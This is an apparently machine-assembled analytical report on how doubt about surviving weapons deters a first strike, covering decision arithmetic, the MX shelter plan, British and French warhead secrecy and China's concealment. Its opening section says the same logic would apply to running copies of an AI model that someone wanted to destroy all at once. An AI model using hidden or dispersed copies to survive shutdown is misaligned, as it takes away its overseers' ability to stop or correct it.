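# Uncertainty about surviving forces as a substitute for numbers in deterrence

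## How doubt about surviving weapons can deter an attack

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the would-be attacker expect to lose by it. Nuclear planners have worried most about a *first strike*, which aims to destroy the other side's means of retaliation before it can use them. A first strike that destroys every weapon able to retaliate is a *disarming strike*. A defender can guard against this by building a force so large or so well protected that much of it would survive any attack, but it is cheaper to leave the attacker unsure what would survive. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, but it would also apply to computing centres or running copies of an AI model if someone wanted to destroy them all at once.

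How well doubt deters an attack depends on how sure the attacker must be of destroying all the target's weapons before it will strike. If the attacker requires certainty, a small doubt protects the target. If the attacker would accept a 70 per cent chance of success, the target needs a lot of doubt or a lot of weapons.

The usual standard for a safe force is *assured retaliation*, the ability to strike back with certainty after the worst first strike the enemy could make. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2013), a scholar of strategy at Renmin University in Beijing, defines that strike as a surprise attack with no early warning, when the victim's forces are at their everyday level of alert. Wu lists four ways to meet the standard. A state can build so many weapons that the fate of any single one hardly matters, or keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times.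 It can also launch its silo missiles on warning of an attack, which is dangerous because warnings can be false, or keep land-based missiles moving at random, which is very hard to do. A state that manages none of these can still rely on *first-strike uncertainty*, the attacker's doubt that a first strike would destroy everything able to retaliate. One way to produce that doubt is *opacity*, the deliberate withholding of facts about a force (whether it exists, how large it is, where it is).

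### The attacker's sum

Howard (2016), following the political scientist Susan Martin, compares the losses from attacking, multiplied by the likelihood that the attacker will suffer them, with the benefits, multiplied by the likelihood of getting them. *Deterrence by punishment* raises the expected losses by making painful retaliation more likely, while *deterrence by denial* lowers the expected benefits by making the attack less likely to achieve its purpose.

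The comparison needs one more term, because leaving the target alone may also cost the attacker something. Let G be the gain the attacker expects from striking, W the cost of leaving the target alone, p the chance of damaging retaliation, and L the loss that such retaliation would cause. Striking is then worth G − pL, and holding back is worth −W. An attack pays only if the first figure is greater than the second, which comes to

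G + W > pL

Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold. The attack stops paying once p reaches (G + W)/L.

If L is 100, G is 5 and W is 0, the threshold is 5 per cent, so the attacker could be 95 per cent sure of a clean disarming strike and still have nothing to gain from it. If W rises to 20 and the other values stay the same, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The target has the same weapons and secrets and could do as much damage as before, but a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, which was more than enough to deter in the first case, no longer is. On this arithmetic, Wu's question "how uncertain is enough?" can't be answered until someone specifies what the attacker fears from waiting.

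W is easy to forget, since a peaceful status quo seems harmless to anyone content with it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter listed things that might raise W by making restraint look dangerous to Moscow: a disastrous defeat in a war on the periphery, the loss of satellite states with revolt spreading into Russia itself, or fear that the United States was about to attack. Under such pressure, he argued, a surprise attack could be the smaller risk. W is large almost by definition in a *preventive attack*, which is made now because the attacker expects the target to be more dangerous later.

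Howard treats denial as a matter of the defender's protections and sets it aside when discussing retaliatory weapons. That separation seems too sharp for hidden weapons. If the attacker wants to disarm the target, a missile that survives may be fired back, which is punishment, but its survival also means that the attack has failed to provide the safety it was meant to achieve. Concealment can therefore raise p and lower G at the same time.

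An attacker may not have a single number in mind for p. In *Uncertainty and Deterrence* (2016), Ben-Haim argues that probabilities are too structured to represent how little decision makers know. He proposes that planners identify the worst outcome they can tolerate, then choose the option that does no worse than that across the widest range of errors in their estimates. If an attacker's best guess for p is 2 per cent, with L at 100, G at 5 and W at 0, the expected value favours striking by 3. But this advantage disappears if the guess is three percentage points too low, and against a well-hidden force the error could easily be larger. An attacker who reasons in Ben-Haim's way may therefore hold back despite the positive expected value. However, the same caution can favour a strike if the attacker is most uncertain about what the target will do when left alone.

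### What the attacker can be unsure about

People who write about uncertainty in deterrence often group together doubts that have quite different effects. The attacker may not know where the weapons are, how many there are, if any, or whether retaliation would follow even if some survived.

A state can disclose exactly how many weapons it has and still leave an attacker unsure where to aim. Wu attributes this *location uncertainty* mainly to concealment and mobility, and cites the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles without any evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Those strikes were conventional, so the coalition had to find each vehicle, whereas a nuclear attacker could try to blanket the area.

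Doubt about the number of weapons is riskier for the defender, because the attacker may wrongly conclude that there are few or none. A defender who keeps the number secret also loses the simplest way to correct that mistake.

The attacker also cannot be sure how the victim would respond. The victim's leaders may be dead, cut off from their forces, or unwilling to fire because doing so would bring a second and larger attack on their own cities. None of this depends on how many missiles have survived. In the decision rule, p is roughly the chance that some weapons survive multiplied by the chance that the survivors are used and reach their targets. A defender can have a high chance of the first and almost no chance of the second, or the reverse.

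Mahnken and Evans (2019), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict*, classify ambiguity differently, by whether it concerns the size and scope of an arsenal, which forces are nuclear and which conventional, or the conditions under which a state would use nuclear weapons. This report treats the first two as doubts about numbers, since a missile that might carry either kind of warhead leaves the nuclear count uncertain. Mahnken and Evans worry that an enemy who means to hit only conventional forces may hit nuclear ones by mistake, and that the victim may read this as the start of a nuclear war. Doubt about which forces are nuclear can therefore make a deliberate attack less attractive while making accidental escalation more likely.

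### From Healey's 5 per cent to first-strike uncertainty

The best-known number in this literature comes from Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s. In his memoirs, which Wu quotes, Healey wrote that an American threat to retaliate needed 5 per cent credibility to deter Moscow, but 95 per cent to reassure Western Europe. He was referring to doubt about American will rather than surviving weapons, since the United States had the weapons but might not have used them on behalf of Europe at the risk of its own cities. Under the decision rule, his 5 per cent figure assumes that whatever Moscow stood to gain in Europe, together with whatever it feared from waiting, came to no more than a twentieth of the harm it would suffer from American retaliation. That assumption may have been sound, but the figure applies to another conflict only if the stakes there have the same proportions.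 Healey's 95 per cent figure also implies that a level of doubt that is enough to deter an enemy can leave allies badly frightened.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made the survival of weapons part of the argument. His essay "The Bishops and the Bomb", in The New York Review of Books of June 16, 1983, discussed the American Catholic bishops' letter on war and peace and the report of a presidential commission on strategic forces. Bundy's idea is known as *existential deterrence*. As long as each side keeps enough survivable strength that no leader could expect to disarm the other completely, nuclear war stays overwhelmingly unattractive to both, whatever the details of doctrine or the balance of warheads. The argument depends on that condition, which both superpowers had already met when Bundy wrote.

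Marc Trachtenberg, a historian, dropped the condition. In his *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985) the mere existence of nuclear forces is enough, because any armed conflict then carries some irreducible risk of escalating to nuclear war, and leaders who know this act more prudently. This asks much less of the defender than Bundy's version does, and it also promises less. It gives a reason for general caution, and says little about whether a state bent on a disarming strike would call it off. The same article concludes that the strategic balance did matter in 1962, so it would be odd to enlist Trachtenberg for the view that numbers are irrelevant. (Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", a threat whose execution is not wholly under the threatener's control, is a close relative.)

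The term "first-strike uncertainty" comes from Devin Hagerty's study of the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, published in the winter of 1995–96. Neither state had a declared arsenal, and nobody outside could say how many weapons were assembled or ready. Hagerty thought this uncertainty was enough, because deterrence required only a little doubt among the attacker's leaders about whether they could destroy all of the victim's nuclear weapons before it retaliated. He also argued that deterrence between two such opaque states should be sturdier than it had been between the superpowers, partly because the superpowers, unlike the new nuclear states, aimed at each other's forces and so had reason to fire early.

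Hagerty's version of the claim is very strong. Healey was writing about a large, visible force that might not be used, and Bundy about two large forces that could survive an attack. The forces Hagerty considered were neither large nor proven to be survivable, so deterrence depended almost entirely on the attacker's doubt that it could destroy them all.

### Wohlstetter's case for planning

Wohlstetter had argued against this line of thought decades before Hagerty named it. His 1959 *Foreign Affairs* essay responds to the journalist Richard Rovere's remark that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were dispersed to ten different places, each in a shelter that could survive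 anywhere outside the lip of the bomb crater, the chance of a given bomber surviving the attack directed at it would be on the order of one in a million. At that probability, with G at 5 and W at 0, the decision rule requires L to be 5 million to deter an attack, compared with 100 in the earlier example.

Survival was also only one of Wohlstetter's six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force must operate stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, penetrate the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If a weapon has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the last five requirements, and those chances are independent, it has about a 33 per cent chance of meeting all five. If each chance is 50 per cent, the combined chance is about 3 per cent.

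Wohlstetter argued that much of the uncertainty about nuclear war does not deter an attack, because it is the defender's and not the attacker's. Some military writers had based their faith in deterrence on the uncertainties of nuclear war. "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his," Wohlstetter wrote. American doubts about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, for example, would not restrain a Soviet planner, who knows how accurate they are. The attacker can also watch how the defender performs at each hurdle and choose a day when the odds look good.

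Wohlstetter nonetheless thought that matching the enemy weapon for weapon missed the point. He accepted that mobile, concealed systems such as the Polaris submarine could survive an attack, though he warned that orders might not reach them. He rejected the idea that doubt arises by itself and will protect a country without further effort. This objection has limited force against Bundy, who assumed survivable forces, but it is much stronger against Hagerty.

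Fetter (1996), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, a reply to Hagerty, supports the same view with historical evidence. As late as 1961 the American military believed that massive pre-emptive strikes should let the United States prevail in a general nuclear war, although it expected part of the Soviet long-range force to get through. Some commanders recommended such an attack. They had more than a seed of doubt about a clean disarming strike, since they expected not to achieve one, but they were willing to attack anyway. In the terms used here, they put L low or W high. No president took the advice, so the episode does not show that deterrence failed, but it does show that Hagerty's condition can hold in full while some of a president's advisers still favor attacking.

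Fetter and Wu also disagree about whether an attacker who knows little about an opponent will overestimate or underestimate it. Wu expects overestimation because each side sees its own weaknesses clearly and assumes the worst about the other's strength, so both hold back. Fetter grants that opacity could make states cautious, but thinks it could equally lead a state to underestimate its opponent's ability or will to respond. He notes that American officers became less enthusiastic about preventive war as the Soviet posture became less opaque. Secrecy also hides mistakes from the people who might correct them, as with the badly camouflaged missile sites in Cuba in 1962. Wu's assumption is reasonable for an attacker who fears the target's weapons, but much less safe for one who is looking for a reason to attack.

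The absence of nuclear war in past crises is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Fetter compares it to the 24 successful launches that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. If each crisis carried a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten crises without one.

### The same effect with fewer weapons

Doubt is meant to replace a calculation that a U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) describes with some irony. Planners decide what losses the enemy would find unacceptable and work out how many weapons must reach their targets to inflict them. They then allow for duds, misses and breakdowns, estimate how many missiles and aircraft would survive the worst attack, and add a safety factor. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, supplied the figure for unacceptable losses. According to *Deterrence via Intentional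 Civilian Targeting* (Payne, 2023), he judged in 1964 that destroying about 25 per cent of the Soviet population, some 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would finish the country as a national society.

Forces built to such a standard are expensive, and the attacker may be able to add warheads for less than the defender spends on targets. Wohlstetter estimated that one missile costing perhaps $16 million could eliminate an unprotected bomber squadron worth half a billion, a cost advantage for the attacker of at least ten to one after allowing for misses. The argument over numbers continues. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, call nuclear superiority a fool's gambit and blame its appeal on a confusion between deterring an enemy and compelling one to act. Doubt about surviving weapons might deter an enemy but would not compel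 one to act.

Uncertainty *substitutes for numbers* in the sense that a smaller force with uncertain survival can have the same deterrent effect as a larger one. Suppose that the attacker's threshold is a 25 per cent chance that at least one weapon survives. Twenty-nine exposed weapons, each with a 1 per cent chance of surviving, would roughly meet that threshold, and so would two hidden weapons with a little over 13 per cent each. This calculation assumes that each weapon's fate is independent of the others'. It would not hold if there were a *common-cause loss*, in which one leak or shared weakness gives away several weapons at once.

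It also assumes that a single surviving weapon can do the full damage L. If one weapon does damage of only 20, rather than the 100 in the earlier examples, while G stays at 5 and W at 20, then G + W is 25, which is more than L. The attack is then worthwhile even if that weapon is certain to be used in retaliation, so doubt about where it is hidden cannot deter the attack.

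## Known numbers and hidden places in the MX plan and at sea

Between 1979 and 1981 the United States planned to hide 200 MX missiles in the deserts of Nevada and Utah while letting the Soviet Union check that there were only 200. The MX was a land-based intercontinental nuclear missile with ten warheads. American planners expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy most of the existing Minuteman missiles, which stood in underground silos at known locations. President Carter announced the plan on September 7, 1979, at a projected cost of $33 billion, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the design in *MX Missile Basing* (1981).

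### One missile among 23 shelters

The Air Force meant to build 4,600 concrete shelters about a mile apart, so that one warhead could destroy only one of them. The shelters would form 200 clusters of 23, each with one missile, 22 decoys and a transporter truck. Earth barriers would keep the missile from leaving its cluster. Each decoy was a concrete structure weighing 500,000 pounds, the same as the missile with its launching gear, and the designers also tried to match the missile's centre of gravity and magnetic field. The truck, about 200 feet long, would visit the shelters and at each one either unload the missile or pretend to. The missile would then normally stay in its shelter until it needed maintenance. If the Air Force suspected that the Soviets had located the missiles, it could move all of them to new shelters in 9 to 12 hours.

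Hiding which shelters held missiles was harder than building the shelters. A loaded truck presses the ground down by thousandths of an inch and measurably tilts the ground around it. The equipment in an occupied shelter draws 10 to 20 kilowatts of power, and a warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons. A driver who knew which stop was the real one might also give the missile away by behaving differently there. Engineers could remove a trace through design, shield it, mask it with noise or reproduce it in the decoys, but they had to do this for scores of traces. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the task equivalent to developing a new technology. It knew of no physical reason why the task was impossible, but thought nobody could be confident of success before full-scale tests.

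The Soviets also had to be able to count the missiles, because arms control agreements limited them. The Air Force would assemble each missile slowly and in the open, where satellites could watch, and take it to its cluster along a single special road. For later checks, the truck would secretly move the missile to the cluster's maintenance building and leave a decoy in every shelter. Crews would then clear five feet of earth from the shelter roofs and lift two concrete plugs out of each. For two days, satellites could look through the holes, and through matching notches in the decoys, to check that no shelter held an extra missile. The crews would then close the roofs, and the truck would return the missile to one of the 23 shelters. The procedure would take a week, and the Soviets would learn nothing about where the missile was. They would also have no reason to think the force smaller than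 it was. Congress's auditors at GAO thought the roof openings unnecessary, because the main method of verification should already prevent anyone from adding missiles undetected.

### The price of hitting every shelter

An attacker who could not tell missiles from decoys would have to aim at all 4,600 shelters. Destroying the 200 missiles, which carried 2,000 warheads, would take at least 4,600 Soviet warheads, or 2.3 for each American one. The Office estimated that destroying a ten-warhead missile in a silo would take no more than two Soviet warheads, or one for every five American ones. Hiding the missiles therefore meant that the attacker needed more than eleven times as many warheads.

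The shelters could provide this protection only if their number kept up with the number of Soviet warheads. The Office estimated that if the Soviets kept building missiles at the pace of the 1970s, they could aim 6,000 to 7,000 warheads at the MX by 1990 and 11,000 to 12,000 by 1995. It assumed a representative goal of 100 surviving missiles and gave each warhead an 85 per cent chance of destroying its shelter. The table shows the results under these assumptions if the missiles' locations stay secret and the attacker, not knowing which shelters it has already destroyed, spreads any spare warheads over all of them again. Costs are in 1980 dollars and include ten years of operation.

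| Soviet warheads aimed at the MX | Missiles expected to survive in 4,600 shelters | Shelters needed for 100 to survive | Cost of a system with that many shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 100 | 4,600 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 | about 17 | 8,250 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 | about 2 | 12,500 | $82.6 billion |

A small missile defence could have doubled the number of warheads needed for an attack without more shelters. The Army proposed to hide a defensive unit in each cluster and have it shoot down the first warhead headed for the shelter that held the missile. Not knowing which shelter that was, the attacker would have to aim two warheads at every one, or 46 for each missile. But the defensive unit also had to be hidden, and it had to look exactly like a missile or a decoy. Deploying it would also have required the United States to amend or leave the treaty limiting missile defences.

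### Why Reagan dropped the shelters

On October 2, 1981, Reagan (1981) announced that the United States would build the MX without the shelters. He said that however many shelters it built, "the Soviets can build more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply."

The Office's findings support much of this. The Soviets could put more, smaller warheads on the big missiles they already had, whereas the United States had to decide how many shelters to build years before it knew how many warheads they would face. To have enough by 1991, it would have had to decide by 1983 or 1984 to build 2,000 a year. The Office thought such a fast programme might persuade the Soviets not to compete, but then the United States would have paid for thousands of shelters it turned out not to need.

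Reagan also claimed that the missiles would be just as vulnerable in shelters as in the existing silos. This was too strong a claim about the full plan. The Office thought shelters would be little better than silos if there were only half as many shelters as attacking warheads. By 1990 there would have been about two-thirds as many, although by 1995 there would have been well under half as many. Reagan's claim fits the smaller plan he also rejected, for 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. According to a local report in Utah Digital Newspapers, his officials thought that system could not survive even the Soviet forces of 1981.

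At the announcement, a reporter suggested that the real reasons for the decision were opposition from the Mormon Church and from Reagan's friend Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada. Reagan denied it. Local people did have grounds to object, because construction would have brought 25,000 to 40,000 workers into thinly populated country, and thousands of square miles of rangeland might never have recovered. The military argument was strong enough on its own, but political and local opposition may still have influenced the decision.

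Reagan proposed putting the MX in strengthened silos for the time being. Medalia's *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program* (1981) reports that his administration defended the proposal partly by arguing that harder silos would make Soviet planners less sure of destroying the missiles. Critics replied that the Soviets could improve their accuracy or aim more warheads at each silo, and that they would waste none of those warheads on decoys because every silo would hold a missile.

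The shelters failed a demanding standard, since a hundred surviving missiles would have carried a thousand warheads, enough for assured retaliation on a very large scale. Against 7,000 Soviet warheads, the original 4,600 shelters would still have saved about 17 missiles with some 170 warheads. Even against 12,000, the chance that no missile survived would have been only about 11 per cent. If Hagerty was right that leaders need only a little doubt to hold back, a Soviet leader would have had more than enough. The cancellation is therefore poor evidence that hiding cannot deter, because the planners were using hidden places to guarantee a large number of survivors and the guarantee became too expensive.

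### What hiding is worth

It is easier to see how hiding substitutes for numbers in a smaller force. Suppose a state has 20 hidden weapons. The attacker finds each one with probability 0.9 and destroys it, once found, with probability 0.9, so each weapon is lost with probability 0.81. If their fates are independent, the attacker destroys all 20 with probability 0.81^20, or about 1.5 per cent. The attacker would have the same chance of destroying 40 visible weapons, 0.9^40, so hiding the 20 weapons protects against total loss as well as doubling their number would, even though the hiding places fail nine times out of ten.

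More generally, let f be the chance of finding a weapon and k the chance of destroying one that has been found. Then n hidden weapons give the same chance of a clean disarming strike as N visible ones when

N/n = 1 + ln f / ln k

With f and k both at 0.9, the ratio is 2. If the attacker finds only half the weapons, it rises to about 7.6. It also rises if the attacker's weapons improve. With f at 0.9 and k at 0.99, one hidden weapon is worth about 11.5 visible ones, because a visible weapon has almost no chance of surviving. American silos were roughly in this position as Soviet accuracy improved, which explains why hiding looked so attractive. Better searching lowers the ratio, which is only 1.1 with f at 0.99 and k at 0.9.

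### One leak for all the weapons

These sums assume that an attacker who finds one weapon learns nothing about the others. In the MX plan that was doubtful, because every missile relied on the same kind of decoy and the same procedures. If Soviet satellites had detected one trace that the engineers had missed, the Soviet Union could have used it to find the missile in each of the 200 clusters, and might have aimed as few as 200 warheads at the whole force instead of 4,600. The Office warned that such a discovery would probably be "a silent event", so the Americans might not have known that they had lost their protection.

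To estimate this danger, suppose the attacker finds each of the same 20 weapons with probability 0.9 and destroys each one it finds with probability 0.99. Each weapon is then lost with probability 0.891. If the discoveries are independent, a disarming strike succeeds with probability 0.891^20, or about 10 per cent. If instead a single leak reveals all the locations with probability 0.9 and none otherwise, the strike succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.99^20, or about 74 per cent.

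The expected number of survivors is 2.18 in both cases, so a planner who looks only at the average will see no difference. In the first case one to four weapons usually survive, while in the second very few or none usually survive, and otherwise all 20 do. The correlation matters most if a single surviving weapon could do nearly all the damage the attacker fears. If the damage were proportional to the number of survivors, the expected loss would be the same in both cases.

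The defender is even worse off if the attacker knows before striking whether it has the leak. Take the attacker from the earlier arithmetic, which holds back at a 25 per cent chance of retaliation. If it had to strike without knowing whether its information covered the weapons, it would face a 26 per cent chance and be narrowly deterred. But an attacker that knows it has the locations faces only an 18 per cent chance that something survives, so it will strike, and it has them nine times out of ten. When discoveries are independent, by contrast, it will have found all 20 weapons only about 12 per cent of the time.

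Here a published total helps the attacker. An attacker that knows there are 20 weapons and has found 20 knows it has found them all. If the total were secret, it could never be sure. The defender has to weigh this advantage of secrecy against the risk of being underestimated.

Adding weapons is poor protection against a leak that affects them all. Doubling the force to 40 under the same secret lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 74 to 60 per cent, while dividing the original 20 among four hiding methods whose leaks are independent lowers it to 54 per cent. Moving the weapons helps if the attacker's information is old, as it might be after months of spying, but the Office pointed out that moving the missiles would not help if the enemy could quickly locate them again.

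### Britain and France

Putting the MX on submarines would have avoided the race between shelters and warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a force of 51 small submarines with four missiles each, with about 28 of the submarines at sea at any time. It judged them highly survivable against existing and foreseeable methods of hunting submarines. The force would have cost about as much as the original shelter plan, and its cost would not have risen as the Soviets added warheads. The first submarines would also have been safe before the others were built, whereas the first few hundred shelters would have protected almost nothing. The Office's reservation was that well over half of America's strategic force would have been at sea in the 1990s, where an unexpected Soviet advance in submarine hunting might have threatened all of it at once.

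Britain and France depend much more heavily on this kind of hiding, since each aims to keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026), speaking in front of the submarine *Le Téméraire* at the Île Longue base, said that it would disappear from view within days and serve as the ultimate guardian of French freedom. When only one boat is on patrol, its missiles either all survive or are all lost. For the boat to match the 20 hidden weapons of the first example, an attacker must have no more than about a 1.5 per cent chance of finding and sinking it before it can fire.

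Both countries used to be fairly open about the size of that load. Britain said it kept no more than 120 operational warheads, and no more than 40 warheads and eight missiles on a submarine, according to RUSI's *Going Ballistic*. It stopped publishing these figures with the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021). The same review raised the ceiling on the whole stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads, although the earlier plan had been to reduce it to 180. This made Britain the first Western nuclear state to increase its stockpile since the end of the Cold War, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021). The British foreign ministry, FCDO (2021), stressed that 260 was a ceiling, not a target or the actual stockpile.

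The British government justified the secrecy by arguing that ambiguity complicates an aggressor's calculations and makes anyone seeking a first-strike advantage less likely to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how this works for a submarine, since knowing how many warheads are on board doesn't help anyone find it. The number matters more to an enemy with missile defences, which could work out how many interceptors it needs if it knew that no more than 40 warheads could arrive. The defence minister, Ben Wallace, cited Russian investment in missile defence when he justified the higher ceiling, according to the Arms Control Association. So the British secrecy mainly adds doubt about how much damage a surviving submarine could do. A critic writing for BASIC, a British research group on nuclear policy, objected that this veil of secrecy would let governments change policy without publicity.

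France went further on March 2, 2026, when President Macron said in a speech at Île Longue that he had ordered more warheads and that France would no longer publish figures for its arsenal, according to Flatoff (2026), in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*. France had until then observed a strict ceiling and been open about its total, which Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) puts at around 290. The increase is the first since 1992, according to Berry (2026), in *Macron says France to increase its nuclear arsenal*. European Pravda's *Macron* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was withholding the figures "to put an end to any speculation", though secrecy normally invites speculation. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* gives the more plausible explanation that France wants adversaries to be less certain in their calculations,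 but it also wants more warheads to get past missile defences and reassure its allies. Healey had similarly argued that allies need far more convincing than enemies do.

In both countries, secrecy about numbers accompanied an increase in warheads. Neither government claimed that its enemies' uncertainty about the total would let it manage with fewer. Both can rely on a few hundred warheads because their submarines are hidden, and they did so for years while the totals were public.

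### Better sensors and better deception

All of this depends on the attacker not finding the weapons. One fear is that satellites, undersea sensors and AI systems that analyze their data will make submarines and mobile missiles much easier to find. In the MX study, the Office already worried about physical traces and about an enemy who pieced together many small observations until a pattern showed where a missile was. These surveillance systems seem well suited to finding such patterns.

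Even partial knowledge of a missile's location would have helped the Soviets. A single sensor hidden in the middle of a cluster's road, if it could distinguish a loaded truck from one carrying a decoy, would reveal which half of the cluster held the missile and reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy it from 23 to about 12. Five such yes-or-no facts are enough to identify one shelter among 23. The Air Force also considered keeping some missiles on trucks that would dash to the nearest shelter when an attack came. The Office thought it technically possible for the Soviets to watch the trucks and redirect warheads in time, though risky for them in the near term, and called the method's long-term prospects uncertain. Whether an attacker could track and target missiles on the move is also an open question for China's mobile missiles today.

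The main reply, which the RAND researcher Edward Geist gives in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), is that AI can also help the side that is hiding by making deception more effective. The MX engineers had planned to let some traces vary at random from one decoy to the next, so that an observer would have no fixed pattern to look for. An AI system that can recognise a real missile in sensor data could also be used to test decoys and improve them until the system can no longer tell them from the missile.

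The possibility of deception also makes true information less useful to an attacker. In the example of the single leak, the attacker who held all the locations faced only an 18 per cent chance of retaliation and would strike. Suppose it now suspects that the defender planted the leak, and that a strike on false locations would leave some weapons intact. If it is 80 per cent sure that the information is genuine, the chance of retaliation rises to about 35 per cent, which is more than enough to deter it. It would have to be about 92 per cent sure before it would attack. The Office similarly noted that a Soviet attack on the MX based on such intelligence might involve considerable risk for the Soviets.

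Geist's reply is strong when the attacker must find every weapon and trust what it has found. It is weaker when all the weapons are hidden in the same way, because the attacker then needs to find only one trace that the defender failed to disguise. Land-based missiles look more exposed to this than submarines, because an observer can get closer to them. Under the MX plan, the public could have walked up to the shelter fences, and the magnetic trace would have been over a million times as strong at 100 feet as at two miles. In 1981 the Office found no scientific basis for predicting a breakthrough in submarine detection. That judgement is 45 years old, and a navy that had since made such a breakthrough would have good reason to keep it secret.

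## China's secrecy about its arsenal since 1964

China has kept both the locations and the number of its nuclear weapons secret since its first nuclear test, on October 16, 1964. By contrast, the MX plan would have hidden the missiles but let the Soviet Union count them, and Britain and France for years published totals while hiding their submarines. For the first twenty years after the test, China's leaders did not trust their force to retaliate, so China is a good case for studying how far secrecy can make up for weakness. Wu used Chinese memoirs, official histories and declassified American intelligence to work out when foreign governments began to believe that China could strike back, and when the Chinese began to believe it themselves.

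### Silos, tunnels and separate warheads

China publishes no count of its warheads, so outsiders have to estimate one. When Wu wrote in 2013, the estimate was about 240.

China also hid its silos. They did not show up in Google Earth, where anyone can find American and Russian silos, although Wu did not claim that American spy satellites had missed them. Under their arms control treaties, the United States and Russia exchanged the coordinates of their silos and promised not to use concealment that would impede verification. China relied mainly on camouflage to protect the DF-5, its first missile able to reach the continental United States. It had only four DF-5s in 1992 and about 20 by 2010.

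China normally keeps its mobile missiles in underground shelters. It spent more than ten years building a network of these shelters, finishing in 1995, and state television later showed tunnels big enough for heavy vehicles, with rails on the floor. If China's leaders learn that an enemy is preparing an attack, the launch vehicles drive out to camouflaged sites, then move to launch sites when ordered to fire. Crews who hear that a satellite is about to pass overhead stop and cover their vehicles. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, soon to be China's paramount leader, described this kind of approach as using modern weapons to fight a guerrilla war.

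China's mobile missiles were cumbersome to move. Even the DF-21, a solid-fuelled missile of the 1980s, travelled with six service trucks, and the older liquid-fuelled missiles needed more to carry their propellant. Crews could fire only from sites surveyed in advance, so an attacker who found and destroyed all the sites could have made the missiles unusable without hitting any of them.

China also stores most of its warheads away from the missiles in peacetime, and troops train to join the two at the launch site. The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin pointed out that China had almost no deployed warheads under the counting rules of American and Russian treaties. This arrangement makes an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely, but in a surprise attack there might be no time to bring out the warheads. If the attacker destroyed the warhead stores, even the best-hidden missiles would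 be left without warheads. The Belfer Center's seminar notice *Merits of Uncertainty* gives Wu's explanation that China puts political control of the weapons ahead of their survival.

### Why disclosure looked dangerous

A state with a large nuclear force can disclose where its missiles are and still expect many to survive an attack. If it has 1,000 missiles and an attacker destroys each one with probability 0.95, about 50 survive. If a state with 20 missiles discloses their locations and faces the same attack, one survives on average, and there is a 36 per cent chance that none does. This is roughly why Chinese strategists thought that American and Soviet disclosure practices would weaken a force like theirs. According to Wu, they believed that revealing the silos would undermine both deterrence and stability.

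Wu also argues that even poor hiding places may leave an attacker unsure that it has found every weapon, and that this doubt has some deterrent value even if the attacker has found them all. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, said that its purpose was to give China "the rudimentary means of counter strike". Wu takes "rudimentary" to mean that retaliation had to be possible but did not have to be certain. He argues that American planners build more weapons to overcome uncertainty, whereas China relies on uncertainty to help deter an attack and so builds fewer.

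This makes China's small force sound more deliberate than it was. Wu's own history describes a missile industry that political factions had nearly paralysed during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of upheaval from 1966 to 1976. One factory made seven stabilising platforms for the DF-5 and its space-rocket version between 1971 and 1977, then five in the first half of 1978, after order had returned. China could not have built a large force in those years even if it had wanted one. But the small size was also partly deliberate. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, quotes Premier Zhou Enlai as saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large".

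Secrecy benefited China by hiding its missiles' locations as well as the fact that, in the 1970s, most of its crews could not fire their missiles without help.

### Moscow unconvinced in 1969

After border clashes in 1969, Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack on China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, argued for unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat permanently. On August 18 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Later that month American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean crews are preparing all their aircraft at once.

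According to Wu, China then had two H-6 bombers and a small number of DF-2 missiles. The H-6, a copy of a Soviet aircraft, could in theory have reached Moscow on a one-way flight. Nie had called it clumsy, slow and vulnerable to enemy radar and missiles. The DF-2 could hit a few cities in the Soviet Far East, but it depended on fixed equipment, and crews had to launch it within hours of fuelling. The missile force was in no condition to use these weapons well. In July 1967 the military leadership had appointed a general to command it without telling him, and he still did not know about the appointment when political opponents denounced him 43 days later.

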